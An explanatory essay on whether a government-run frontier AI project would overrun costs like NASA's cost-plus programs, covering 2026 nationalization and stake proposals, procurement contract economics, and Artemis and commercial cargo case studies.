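# Would a state-run frontier AI project behave like a cost-plus space program?

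## What would a state-run frontier AI project be, and who wants one?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Companies do almost all of that work, led in the United States by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which people call private labs. A government project would be one in which a state funds and directs the building of frontier AI, whoever employs the staff. No government runs one at the frontier today. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is a large federal AI program, but its main aim is to apply AI to science.

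Some people want a government project because they doubt that the labs are secure or cautious enough, or because they distrust the labs' owners. A common reply is that the government would build AI the way NASA builds rockets, late and over budget, because it would reimburse its contractors whatever the work cost. Whether this is right depends on who owns the project, who does the work and on what terms they are paid, which the debate tends to conflate.

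A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a training run is a computation that adjusts them over weeks or months until the model performs well. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, a data center that can draw as much power as a city, and researchers who can tell which of many possible training recipes will work. They learn this by experiment, so a lab typically does many small runs before a large one. It then trains the model further, tests it and fixes problems, and by then work on the next model has already begun. Chips and power make up much of the cost, and a government would have to buy them from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

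### How a government pays for work like this

Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the costs that procurement rules allow and adds a fee. Part of the fee may be an award fee, which depends on how the government rates the contractor's performance. A fixed-price contract sets the price in advance, so the contractor bears any overrun and keeps any saving. A milestone payment is a fixed sum that the government pays only when the contractor has demonstrated an agreed result, such as a successful test flight.

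The contract is only one part of a state-run project's design. A government that wanted a frontier model could organize the work in at least four ways, and the space program has used all of them.

1. Agency staff build it. In the early 1960s NASA's own engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama designed the Saturn I rocket and built most of its first stages. The AI version would be federal employees training models in a federal data center.
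2. A contractor-operated laboratory builds it. The government owns the site and a university or company runs it, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Most US national laboratories work this way, Los Alamos among them.
3. A prime contractor builds it at cost-plus. Boeing makes the core stage of NASA's Space Launch System, the agency's Moon rocket, on these terms. For AI, the Pentagon might hire a lab, or a consortium of labs, to develop a model to its specification and repay the chips, electricity and salaries.
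4. The state buys results from competing companies. NASA agreed fixed sums with SpaceX and Boeing, payable milestone by milestone, for capsules to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The AI version would be fixed payments to two or more labs for models that pass agreed tests.

Only the prime-contractor form is a cost-plus program in the critics' sense. Agency staff draw salaries, and nobody earns a fee. Companies that compete at fixed prices pay for their own overruns. A laboratory is harder to classify. The government repays the operator's costs and usually adds a fee, so on paper the contract looks much like Boeing's. But the operator manages a permanent institution on government property, and the government can replace the operator while keeping the site and most of the staff, as it has done at Los Alamos. The NASA comparison therefore applies only partly to a laboratory.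 Real programs also mix the forms, which makes it harder to identify the effects of any one form.

Ownership is also a separate choice. A state could seize a lab and fund it by milestones, or own nothing and run the whole effort on cost-plus contracts. A state that only holds shares in a lab or licenses its models does not have a state-run project, because it neither funds nor directs the building.

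### The national security case

The best-known official call came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*) to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Despite the wartime name, the commission envisioned using contractors. It wanted Congress to provide multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies.

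Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had popularized the idea a few months earlier. In *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he plainly thinks the alternatives are worse.

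His argument starts from the military value of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. He reasons that if it will decide wars, foreign states will send their best spies to steal it, and no company can keep them out without help from the intelligence agencies. He adds that no chief executive should command such a weapon, and that courts, laws and a military chain of command have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the labs' own governance schemes "collapsed the first time they were tested". On safety, he argues that competing companies may each be unwilling to stop for three months over an ambiguous warning sign, while a single project with a lead could give up some of that lead to do so.

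All three points concern who is in charge. None requires civil servants to write the code, and Aschenbrenner does not expect them to. He suggests that the labs, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracting, and that the Pentagon's relationship with the labs "might look like" the one it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Critics of cost-plus complain about a very similar arrangement. Aschenbrenner recognizes the danger, and calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open variable, one that he says hardly anyone has worked on.

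A few people have since tried to work out how such a project should be run. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports on a twelve-month inquiry into how to set up and secure a national effort. It starts from the premise that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralizing is wise, and asks how to make it less dangerous if it happens. Among other things, she proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse a training run.

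She also describes a legal route that would not require the government to buy anything. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept national defense contracts. Read literally, the act would let the government direct so much computing power to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

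### The case from the left

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers the security state, wants to use the same statute, the Defense Production Act, to take the companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), a column published on October 30, argued that a technology its own makers say could kill everyone cannot stay in the hands of a few very rich men. Some readers took this for a bailout proposal. Three days later he reprinted the column as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* and explained that the owners "should get nothing". He wrote that he had not known France paid industry heavily for its nationalizations in the 1980s. His newsletter had already proposed using the act in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, which describes the law as messy.

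Confiscation without payment looks like the weakest part of the plan. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and a power to compel contracts is much narrower than a power to seize firms.

Others on this side would wait for a crash. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should end up owning it, unlike in 2008. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make a similar case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They complain that both labs were founded to protect the public from corporate AI and then became what they had warned about.

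These writers want a change of owner. The researchers who didn't quit could be in the same jobs after a seizure, and the state would still have to decide how to fund them. Whether the NASA objection applies to this version therefore depends on decisions made after nationalization.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would lose his company to nationalization, but he has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He also said that nationalization did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", as Wilkins reported in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

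### The talks about government shares

Most of the political activity in 2026 has concerned a public shareholding, a much smaller step than a state-run project. Altman first raised the idea with the Trump administration in 2025. The two sides had been talking for over a year without setting terms when The Decoder published *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

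State control of frontier AI became a public argument in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, payable in stock. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes this as an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". The fund would hold half the voting shares, and Sanders's office valued it at $7 trillion, enough for a yearly dividend of $1,000 to every American, according to Tom's Hardware. Paying that to about 340 million people would take roughly 5% of the fund each year. The shares would come with board seats, and Sanders wants the government to use them to block decisions that hurt citizens, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute.

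President Trump liked the general idea of a public stake, telling reporters on June 5 that it "would be a beautiful thing" (Axios, *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*, 2026). Industry supporters were thinking of a stake of 1% to 5%. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the Sanders bill and warned of nationalization (Ma, Fortune, 2026).

On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to a CNBC figure that Mike Masnick quotes in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Masnick thinks the public dividend is a pretext and that the companies would be paying Trump to leave them alone. The timing gives him some support, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release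 its most powerful models widely. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that owning shares in OpenAI would also give the government a financial interest in that decision.

A person familiar with the talks about the offer called them very preliminary. The government had bought its 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, but a deal with the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress. OpenAI wanted the other labs to give up similar stakes, and Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would. In June, officials were reported to be sounding out Anthropic as well as OpenAI about partnerships. But by July 6 Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

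Two weeks later Michael Bloomberg attacked Trump's ownership plan, saying it would make "George Orwell blush" (Roytburg 2026, in Fortune). Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a deal as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. As of the start of December 2026, there is no public sign of an agreed stake or of a law to permit one, so the 5% is best treated as an offer that is still open.

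Neither plan would create a government project. With a 5% stake, the government would be a minor shareholder. With half the votes and seats on every board, it could block decisions and perhaps steer the labs, but private investors would still pay for the chips and the labs would still compete.

### Objections, and control by degrees

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft". In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 8, 2026), he says that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. His main argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, so it helps to have many firms trying different ones. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown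 a few years ago. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to pick which firms and methods deserve support. Thierer expects review procedures and licensing to follow, then favoritism, and eventually a regulated monopoly. To address concerns about shared wealth or safety, he prefers broad taxes and general rules.

This is a serious objection to a single merged project like the one Aschenbrenner describes, which would deliberately remove competition. It applies much less to a government that buys results from several rival labs, because that arrangement depends on competition. A 5% shareholding would preserve most of the rivalry, although it is reasonable to worry that the government would favor the labs that gave it shares.

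Other analysts think the government is more likely to build up control gradually, whether or not it owns shares, than to take over AI companies outright. They also use the phrase "soft nationalization", but to mean this gradual process. It might begin with reporting duties and resident inspectors, and go on to security rules, approval of large training runs, and government nominees on boards. They argue that a full takeover would be legally and politically very hard, since much frontier work sits inside some of the world's largest corporations, and that the government can get most of what it wants with lesser measures. Some add that nuclear weapons are a misleading precedent, because armies also depend on electricity, steel and computing, which the state has mostly bought as a customer.

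Events in 2026 fit this view fairly well. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard recounts that the Pentagon threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act to force changes to Anthropic's terms of service, then designated the company a supply-chain risk. By the summer the White House was deciding on model release dates. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds that oversight is growing in both the United States and China, and warns that the word "nationalization" can confuse as much as it clarifies.

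Aschenbrenner could answer that it is too early to tell, since the period he predicted had barely begun by the end of 2026. But if government control keeps growing gradually, there may never be a single decision to start a national AI project. The Pentagon would sign a development contract with a lab and later a larger one, and each time someone would have to decide who pays for any cost overruns.

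## Why do cost-plus contracts tend to overrun, and when do they make sense?

One formula covers most of the ways a government can split an overrun with a contractor. The two sides first agree on a target cost and a target fee. At the end of the work, the contractor's fee is

fee = target fee + s × (target cost − actual cost)

where s is the contractor's share of any overrun, or of any saving. The government pays the actual cost plus this fee. In a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, s is 0, so the fee stays the same whatever the work costs. In a firm fixed-price contract, s is 1. Values in between give what procurement officials call incentive contracts.

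Suppose the target cost is $1,000 million, the target fee is $80 million, and the work ends up costing $1,400 million.

| Contractor's share (s) | Fee | Government pays | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 million | $1,480 million | $80 million profit |
| 0.2 | $0 | $1,400 million | breaks even |
| 1 | −$320 million | $1,080 million | $320 million loss |

The table assumes the same actual cost in every row, but s also affects how the contractor works. Say an engineer notices halfway through that a redesign would save $10 million. The company keeps all $10 million if s is 1, $2 million if s is 0.2, and nothing if s is 0. But the redesign would also take up good engineers whom the company could put on its next bid. At s = 0, even honest, hardworking managers will probably let many such savings go.

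Contractors also have little reason to resist an optimistic target. A low estimate helps win the contract and get the program through the legislature, and the company loses nothing when the estimate proves wrong. Cost growth is measured from the figure first agreed, so a low estimate produces it even if nobody wastes anything.

### Minimum fees, ceilings and award fees

Real incentive contracts depart from the formula when the overrun is large. *FAR Overhaul*, the current text of the US government's purchasing rules (the Federal Acquisition Regulation), requires a cost-plus incentive contract to set a minimum and a maximum fee. If the minimum in the example were $30 million, a contractor with a 0.2 share would reach it after an overrun of $250 million. The government would bear all costs beyond that point, and would pay $1,430 million in total for the example's $1,400 million in costs and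 the minimum fee.

A fixed-price incentive contract has a price ceiling instead. With the same 0.2 share and a ceiling of $1,200 million, the government would pay $1,200 million and the contractor would lose $200 million. The stated share can therefore be a poor guide to who pays for a very large overrun.

Award fees depend on officials' judgment instead of a formula. Once or twice a year, say, a board rates the contractor on cost, schedule and technical performance, and a senior official decides how much of the available fee to pay. The regulation recommends award fees for work too complex or uncertain for numerical targets. A contractor whose overall performance is below satisfactory should get no award fee, and contractors can't earn back fees they missed in an earlier period.

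How much this restrains costs depends on how heavily officials weight cost and how strictly they mark. On the contracts for NASA's Moon rocket, cost control typically counted for only 25% of the evaluation, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Transition of the Space Launch System to a Commercial Services Contract* (2023). If the $80 million in the example were an award fee with that weighting, the worst possible mark on cost would take away $20 million after a $400 million overrun, which is equivalent to an s of 0.05. This assumes harsh marking, but an earlier audit by the same office cites a finding by Congress's auditors that the government had paid billions in award fees regardless of results.

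US law bans cost-plus contracts in which the fee grows with the bill, because they reward the contractor for wasting money. If the fee in the example were 8% of actual cost, it would rise from $80 million to $112 million, and the contractor would earn eight cents on every dollar it wasted. In the formula, s would be −0.08, which is worse than s = 0. The defense procurement statute, which FindLaw reproduces, also caps the fixed fee for research and development at 15% of the estimated cost.

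The ban weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. A contractor whose last program was expensive can use it to support a higher cost estimate, and so a higher fee, when negotiating the next one. The fixed fee can also rise when the government adds work to a contract.

### Why anyone signs a cost-plus contract

Private buyers, who spend their own money, also use cost-plus contracts. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, studied non-residential building in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Private owners negotiated 44% of their projects with a chosen contractor and put only 18% out to open competitive bidding. Negotiated contracts in that industry are mostly cost-plus, while competitively bid ones are usually fixed-price. Owners were more likely to negotiate complicated projects, and they tended to give negotiated work to larger, more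 experienced firms. Public agencies in the region, whose rules favor bidding, put 97% of their buildings out to open bidding.

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, model a buyer who decides, before signing, how complete a design to pay for and then which type of contract to use. The more complete the design, the less likely it is that something will have to change during the work. Under a fixed price, the contractor doesn't have to do extra work for the original sum, so the two sides must agree on a new price when the buyer can't easily go elsewhere. Under cost-plus, the contractor makes the change and bills the buyer for it.

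For a given design, it follows that cost-plus is the better choice when

(1 − τ) × (value lost in renegotiation) > (cost saved by a fixed price)

Suppose a fixed price would make the work $200 million cheaper, but a design change would cost $500 million in haggling and delay. The fixed price is better only if the chance of a change is below 40%. A complete design costs more when the project is complex, so the buyer settles for a less complete one, which makes changes more likely and favors cost-plus. Bajari and Tadelis (1999), in an earlier version of *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, also concluded that cost-plus is preferable when finishing sooner is worth more, and that the buyer of a complex product does better to make it in-house than to buy it. People who want a government AI project because they fear losing a race could cite both results.

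Renegotiation is expensive even for simple work. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) used highway paving contracts to estimate that the costs of adapting a contract after signing amount to 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. The share is probably larger for something that, unlike a road, nobody has built before, although paving data can't establish that.

The contractor may also be unable to absorb the loss. A company that owes the government a rocket and is $320 million in the red can ask for relief, do the minimum or go bankrupt, and the government may end up with no rocket. Several large defense companies have lost heavily on fixed-price weapons programs.

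US rules follow this reasoning fairly closely. Fixed price is the default, and officials may use cost-reimbursement only if they can't define the requirements well enough or estimate the costs accurately enough. *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, an executive order of April 30, 2026, strengthens the preference for fixed prices by requiring agency heads to approve other contracts above a threshold ($35 million at NASA and $100 million at the Pentagon). But the order exempts research and development from that approval, so a contract to develop a new frontier model probably wouldn't need it. Buying access to a model already on general sale would normally count as a commercial purchase, and US rules forbid cost-reimbursement for those.

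### What a supplier does when it keeps the savings

Raising s can remedy weak incentives, but *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the classic warning against doing this everywhere. It compares a private contractor, who receives an agreed price and keeps any savings, with a government employee who runs the same facility. Each can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. The key assumption is that no contract can specify all the quality the government wants.

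An effort e at cost-cutting saves c(e) dollars but reduces quality by an amount worth b(e) dollars. The socially best level of effort is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, so that one more dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the lost quality. The contractor doesn't pay for the lost quality, so it keeps cutting until c′(e) = 1, which is too far. It also does too little to improve quality, because it must bargain with the government for payment and, in the model, gets only half the benefit.

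The government employee needs permission for any change, so someone considers the damage first. But the employee gets at most half of the gain from a good idea, and less if the government can carry it out with a replacement, so they put too little effort into both tasks. In this model, private supply is always cheaper, but its quality may be better or worse.

An immigration detention center in New Jersey shows how this can go wrong. A company called ESMOR won the contract by clearly underbidding a rival, partly because it had assumed lower wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but its terms still allowed the company to hire guards whose experience was guarding warehouse goods. The company also failed to meet the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service did too little to enforce them. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called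 the police from a pay phone.

Hart and colleagues think the case for government operation is plausible for prisons and very strong for the armed forces and foreign policy. They favor private companies for weapons, because a government can test whether a missile meets its stated range and private suppliers probably have stronger reasons to develop better designs.

Frontier AI has something in common with both missiles and prisons. A contract can require a score on an agreed test, but it can't easily require researchers to follow up an odd result that might be a warning, or to delay a training run because they are uneasy about it. A lab working for a fixed price could save money by cutting back on this kind of care, as long as the model passed the test.

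The model doesn't cover cost-plus contracts because it assumes that nobody can verify the supplier's costs. The paper mentions only in passing that the United States once paid private hospitals this way, and that it proved extremely expensive. Still, a contractor that keeps none of the savings has no direct financial reason to skimp on safety work. For dangerous technology, that advantage may be worth some waste.

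### Other reasons why programs overrun

Large cost-plus programs usually have several other features that raise costs, and critics often blame the contract for all of them.

When there is only one supplier, it can ask for a high fixed price at the start, and the taxpayer loses the money without any overrun. Competition is also hard to restore later. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had let contractors build proprietary data into the design of its Moon rocket, which effectively kept other companies from competing to make it. An agency can't fix this by having companies compete on the fee alone. Bajari and colleagues point out that efficient contractors may have better work available elsewhere and so want higher fees, in which case the lowest fee would tend to come from an inefficient contractor.

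Another cause of overruns is a customer that keeps changing the project. In *Do Firm-Fixed Price Contracts Curb Cost Growth?*, Sobel and Tibor (2022) studied why NASA spacecraft bought at fixed prices still rose in cost. Some contractors made mistakes in design or manufacture, or wrongly assumed that a new spacecraft would closely resemble an old one. But NASA also added instruments that forced a redesign, delivered other instruments late, and ran short of money at awkward times. These disruptions would have raised costs under any contract.

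Legislators may want the spending for its own sake. A member of Congress with a rocket factory in the district has reason to keep the program alive and little reason to want it done with fewer people. A fixed price doesn't remove this motive, because Congress can order more rockets. Bringing the work in-house doesn't remove it either. Hart and colleagues argue that politicians who want to hand out jobs will tend to keep too much work inside the government if public payrolls are the easier way to provide those jobs.

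A fixed-price contractor has less incentive to economize from the start if it expects the government to cover some of its losses. Sobel and Tibor observe that NASA's missions are too important to let a spacecraft builder default. Suppose the fixed-price contractor in the example faces its $320 million loss and the government covers $200 million of it. The contractor then bears half of the $400 million overrun, so its real s is 0.5, whatever share the contract specified.

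Government employees may be in a similar position. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to Hart and colleagues, argues that public managers have weak incentives because their budgets are soft, meaning that the funder will rationally add money when the first sum runs out.

Switching to fixed prices changes only how the contractor is paid. If the customer's changing requirements were the main problem, the switch could make things worse, because each change would then have to be negotiated.

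### The selection problem

A raw comparison of overruns on cost-plus and fixed-price contracts overstates how much the fee rule matters, because some of the difference comes from the difficulty of the projects. Officials don't assign contracts at random. Under the regulation, they are supposed to use cost-reimbursement for work that they can't define or estimate, which is the work most likely to overrun under any contract. Companies are also more willing to accept a fixed price for something they already know how to make.

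Sobel and Tibor compared 42 NASA spacecraft from 1999 to 2018, 28 of them cost-plus and 14 fixed-price. On average, the cost-plus spacecraft had 16% more cost growth. That gap is smaller than the usual criticism of cost-plus implies, and the effect of the fee rule itself is probably even smaller. Cost growth stayed below 10% for only three of the 14 fixed-price spacecraft.

Cost growth in the fixed-price group also rose sharply in the later decade, while in the cost-plus group it fell slightly. Sobel and Tibor suggest that fixed prices may be becoming less effective at restraining costs. Or NASA may have begun to use them for spacecraft that were harder to build, in which case selection would explain the trend. It is difficult to tell with so few cases.

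Cost growth figures can also make fixed-price contracts look better than they are. A contractor that must bear any overrun will raise its price to cover the risk. If the company in the example had seen trouble coming, it might have asked for $1,500 million and delivered at that price. The records would show no cost growth, yet the government would have paid $20 million more than the $1,480 million it paid under cost-plus. And when a contractor does take a loss, the government's figures may not include it. The taxpayer saves money in that case, but that doesn't mean the work cost less to do.

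The most useful evidence therefore comes from similar work done for the same customer under different contract terms, or from a program that changed its contract terms partway through. That evidence should include the total price of a working result as well as the cost growth.

### When to expect an overrun

Theory predicts large overruns where most of these conditions hold:

1. The contractor's real share of an overrun is close to zero, after allowing for minimum fees, generous ratings and likely rescues.
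2. The two sides agreed on the cost before anyone had settled the design, and the customer keeps changing what it wants.
3. Only one supplier can do the work, or that supplier controls data that a rival would need.
4. The customer can't cancel the program or let the supplier fail.
5. The people who control the budget benefit from the spending itself, for instance through jobs in their districts.
6. The customer has too few people who can judge the work and enforce the contract.

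## What do NASA's cost-plus and commercial programs show?

Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, met several of these conditions when NASA ordered its later hardware, and the results were about as bad as the theory predicts. In early 2026 NASA canceled or shelved four pieces of that hardware. The combined value of their contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, and NASA had delayed delivery by up to seven years, according to *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), a June 24 memo from the agency's independent auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

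| System and contractor | First value | Value when work stopped | Projected cost if finished | Projected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stage (Boeing) | $962 million | almost $2 billion | $3.7 billion | 7.5 years |
| Stage adapter (Dynetics) | $131 million | $353 million | $497 million | 9 years |
| Launch tower (Bechtel) | $383 million | almost $1.6 billion | $2 billion | over 3.5 years |
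| HALO living module (Northrop Grumman) | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | no estimate | 6 years |

The last two columns show what the auditors think would have happened if NASA had continued. They extended the trend in the contractors' cost and schedule reports, so the figures are rough. In 2024 they thought the tower's cost might reach $2.5 billion, but they lowered that estimate after Bechtel's work improved. NASA replied that the projections assume a mission plan it has since dropped, but it agreed that all four systems had run into significant problems.

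Boeing, Dynetics and Bechtel worked at cost-plus throughout. Northrop Grumman had a fixed price for three years.

### Who caused the overruns

NASA added the upper stage, a more powerful top section for its Moon rocket, to Boeing's existing contract in February 2017. The next year it made the stage a low priority so that Boeing could finish the rocket's first core. By December 2019 NASA had still spent $516 million on the stage, more than half of the original sum. Later cost increases came from changes to the planned missions, keeping workers on longer than expected, and manufacturing and supply problems. Boeing also managed the work poorly, and NASA rated its performance "unsatisfactory" for the period ending in May 2025, citing unrealistic production schedules and the lack of a clear plan to improve.

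The auditors don't say how much of the extra billion dollars came from Boeing's work and how much from NASA's, and it would be hard to work out. NASA canceled the stage in May 2026, before anyone had built a complete one that could fly, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), the annual review of the agency's major projects by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

The auditors do divide the cost growth between NASA and Dynetics for the stage adapter, which was to join the upper stage to the crew capsule. Including options for six more adapters, the contract's potential value rose from $222 million to $486 million. Changes that NASA ordered added $203 million, and overruns by Dynetics added $62 million. On these figures, the customer caused about three-quarters of the growth. In 2019, for example, NASA added $76 million to extend the contract by two years, make the adapter lighter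 and pay for more tests. Dynetics's worst failings came from 2024 onward, when it gave NASA unreliable cost estimates and managed an important subcontractor badly, although NASA still rated it "very good" in 2024.

The launch tower is a better example for critics of cost-plus. Bechtel was hired to build the structure that supports, fuels and powers the rocket before launch, and it underestimated the size and complexity of the job. Under the contract, NASA had to pay for the mistake. In August 2022 alone, NASA added more than $400 million to the contract to match Bechtel's latest estimate. That increase was more than the whole contract had been worth in 2019.

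NASA could press Bechtel to do better mainly by withholding award fees, but the original contract included only $23 million in such fees, about 2% of the eventual overrun. NASA OIG also blames Bechtel for failing to track risks and being reluctant to use NASA's expertise.

But NASA was in a hurry and had signed the contract too early. It needed a new tower mainly because of the rocket's upper stage, which was still at the start of its design, so Bechtel was pricing the tower before NASA had settled the rocket's requirements. NASA then went five years without an official cost baseline for the project.

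Delay also raised the cost directly. NASA officials told GAO that Bechtel's latest cost increase came from keeping its workforce available to install late hardware quickly when it arrived. In February 2026 the tower was about 80% built, but Bechtel had installed only 3% of the cabling. Under a cost-plus contract, the customer pays for workers while they wait. Waiting could cost a government AI project even more, because a large cluster of chips loses value every month it sits idle for lack of a building or power.

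Sources disagree on how much the tower contract grew. GAO reports that NASA put its value at over $1.1 billion in February 2026, well below the inspector general's figure for the same month. Even by the lower figure, the contract's value had nearly tripled.

### HALO under both kinds of contract

HALO, the Habitation and Logistics Outpost, was to be the living quarters of Gateway, a small space station NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon. It is the most informative of the four systems because the same company worked on it under both kinds of contract.

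NASA chose Northrop Grumman in 2019 without a competition, because it thought no other company could build the module in time, and paid it $187 million for a preliminary design. In 2021 they agreed on a firm fixed price, which brought the total to $1.3 billion. NASA was aiming to launch in November 2024, even though the chance of meeting that date was less than 1% according to several schedule analyses. Two years later, with the launch now due in October 2025, an independent review board put the chance of meeting the new date at zero. The board thought the unrealistic schedule might be leading engineers to make worse decisions.

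The requirements were also a problem, because NASA had begun buying HALO before it had fully defined the station. In February 2020 it decided to launch the module and the station's power and propulsion unit on one rocket, which raised concerns that together they would be too heavy for any commercial rocket. The program eventually had to cut more than 1,000 kilograms, mostly from HALO, according to GAO.

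In September 2024 NASA switched HALO from a fixed-price contract to cost-plus with an award fee, saying that a fixed price was difficult to administer for a development project. The contract's value rose to $1.8 billion, and NASA delayed delivery to October 2026. In 2025 a subcontractor found widespread corrosion in the module's main structure, and Northrop Grumman's delivery estimate slipped to July 2028. The auditors project delivery in July 2031.

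The worst delays appeared after the switch to cost-plus, but they are weaker evidence against it than they seem. The subcontractor had presumably made much of the corroded structure while the price was still fixed, and the schedule had been hopeless from the start. Still, the new terms brought neither a realistic date nor a well-managed supply chain, which weakens the case for cost-plus. In its first rating under those terms, NASA said it lacked confidence in the contractor's schedule data.

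HALO also shows how a fixed price can fail to protect the buyer. When the work ran into problems, NASA changed the terms and raised the contract's value by half a billion dollars. NASA OIG doesn't break down the increase, so some of it may have paid for additional work. But the contractor probably paid well under the 100% of the overrun that a fixed price implies.

HALO's cost grew by about 46%, while the combined value of the three contracts that were cost-plus throughout rose to about 2.7 times the original. This comparison favors HALO because its starting figure was set later, which leaves less room for growth under any type of contract. NASA and Northrop Grumman agreed on the $1.3 billion after two years of design work, whereas Bechtel priced its tower before anyone knew what it had to hold.

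In the foreword to *Perfecting Public-Private Partnerships* by Kim and Mangiuca (2026), Dave Cavossa, president of the Commercial Space Federation, attributes cases like this to agencies that sign fixed-price contracts and then manage them like cost-plus development. His federation commissioned the report, and its members want the government to buy more from them at fixed prices. But his explanation fits HALO, because NASA kept control of the station's design and timetable and expected the contractor to absorb the consequences.

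Kim and Mangiuca themselves say that fixed prices work best when requirements are well defined and stable. In response to the June memo, NASA promised to settle requirements earlier and to use fixed prices where feasible. If it uses fixed prices without settling requirements earlier, it will probably repeat the problems it had with HALO.

### Falcon 9 and commercial cargo

The strongest evidence for an alternative to cost-plus contracts comes from NASA's purchase of cargo deliveries to the space station. In 2006 NASA asked companies to develop rockets and capsules for the job. It paid them agreed sums for reaching milestones, while the companies invested their own money and kept ownership of what they built. NASA then bought deliveries at fixed prices.

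SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket under this program. NASA later estimated with its standard cost model that the rocket would have cost $4.0 billion under a traditional approach. SpaceX had spent about $390 million, including $90 million on an earlier, smaller rocket, and NASA verified the figures. Zapata therefore puts the possible saving at up to a factor of ten in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*.

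The $4.0 billion is a model's estimate for a project that NASA never attempted, so the comparison is less direct than it sounds. When NASA's analysts changed the inputs to describe a more commercial project, the estimate fell by a factor of about 2.4, to $1.7 billion. SpaceX spent less than a quarter of that lower estimate, and the model doesn't account for the remaining difference. SpaceX may have been exceptionally good at designing rockets, or the model's estimates may simply be too high.

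NASA said at the time that the reason was difficult to determine, but suggested fewer NASA processes, less oversight and lower overhead. Zapata's *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements* quotes a later NASA statement that smaller workforces, fewer layers of management and less infrastructure can greatly reduce development costs. None of these is a payment term, although a company that keeps what it saves has more reason to look for savings. An agency could also cut its own reviews and management layers on a cost-plus project if Congress and the agency's lawyers allowed it.

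NASA also paid for less than half of the work, contributing $396 million to Falcon 9 and the Dragon cargo capsule while SpaceX invested $454 million. Part of NASA's savings was therefore a cost that private investors took on in the hope of later sales. Another company in the program, Rocketplane Kistler, never completed its vehicle, but the milestone system kept NASA's loss below $50 million.

Zapata calculated that delivering each kilogram of cargo cost NASA $89,000 with SpaceX and $135,000 with Orbital ATK, the program's other supplier, in 2017 dollars. These figures include failed launches. The Space Shuttle would have cost about $272,000 per kilogram if NASA had kept flying it twice a year to carry the same cargo.

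Much of that gap comes from how little the Shuttle would have flown. NASA had to pay for the Shuttle's workforce and facilities every year, however few flights it made. At five flights a year with average loads, Zapata's figure for the Shuttle drops to $96,000, which is less than Orbital ATK charged. NASA didn't need that much cargo, so the commercial contracts were still the better purchase, partly because they let NASA buy a small amount of transport without maintaining a fleet.

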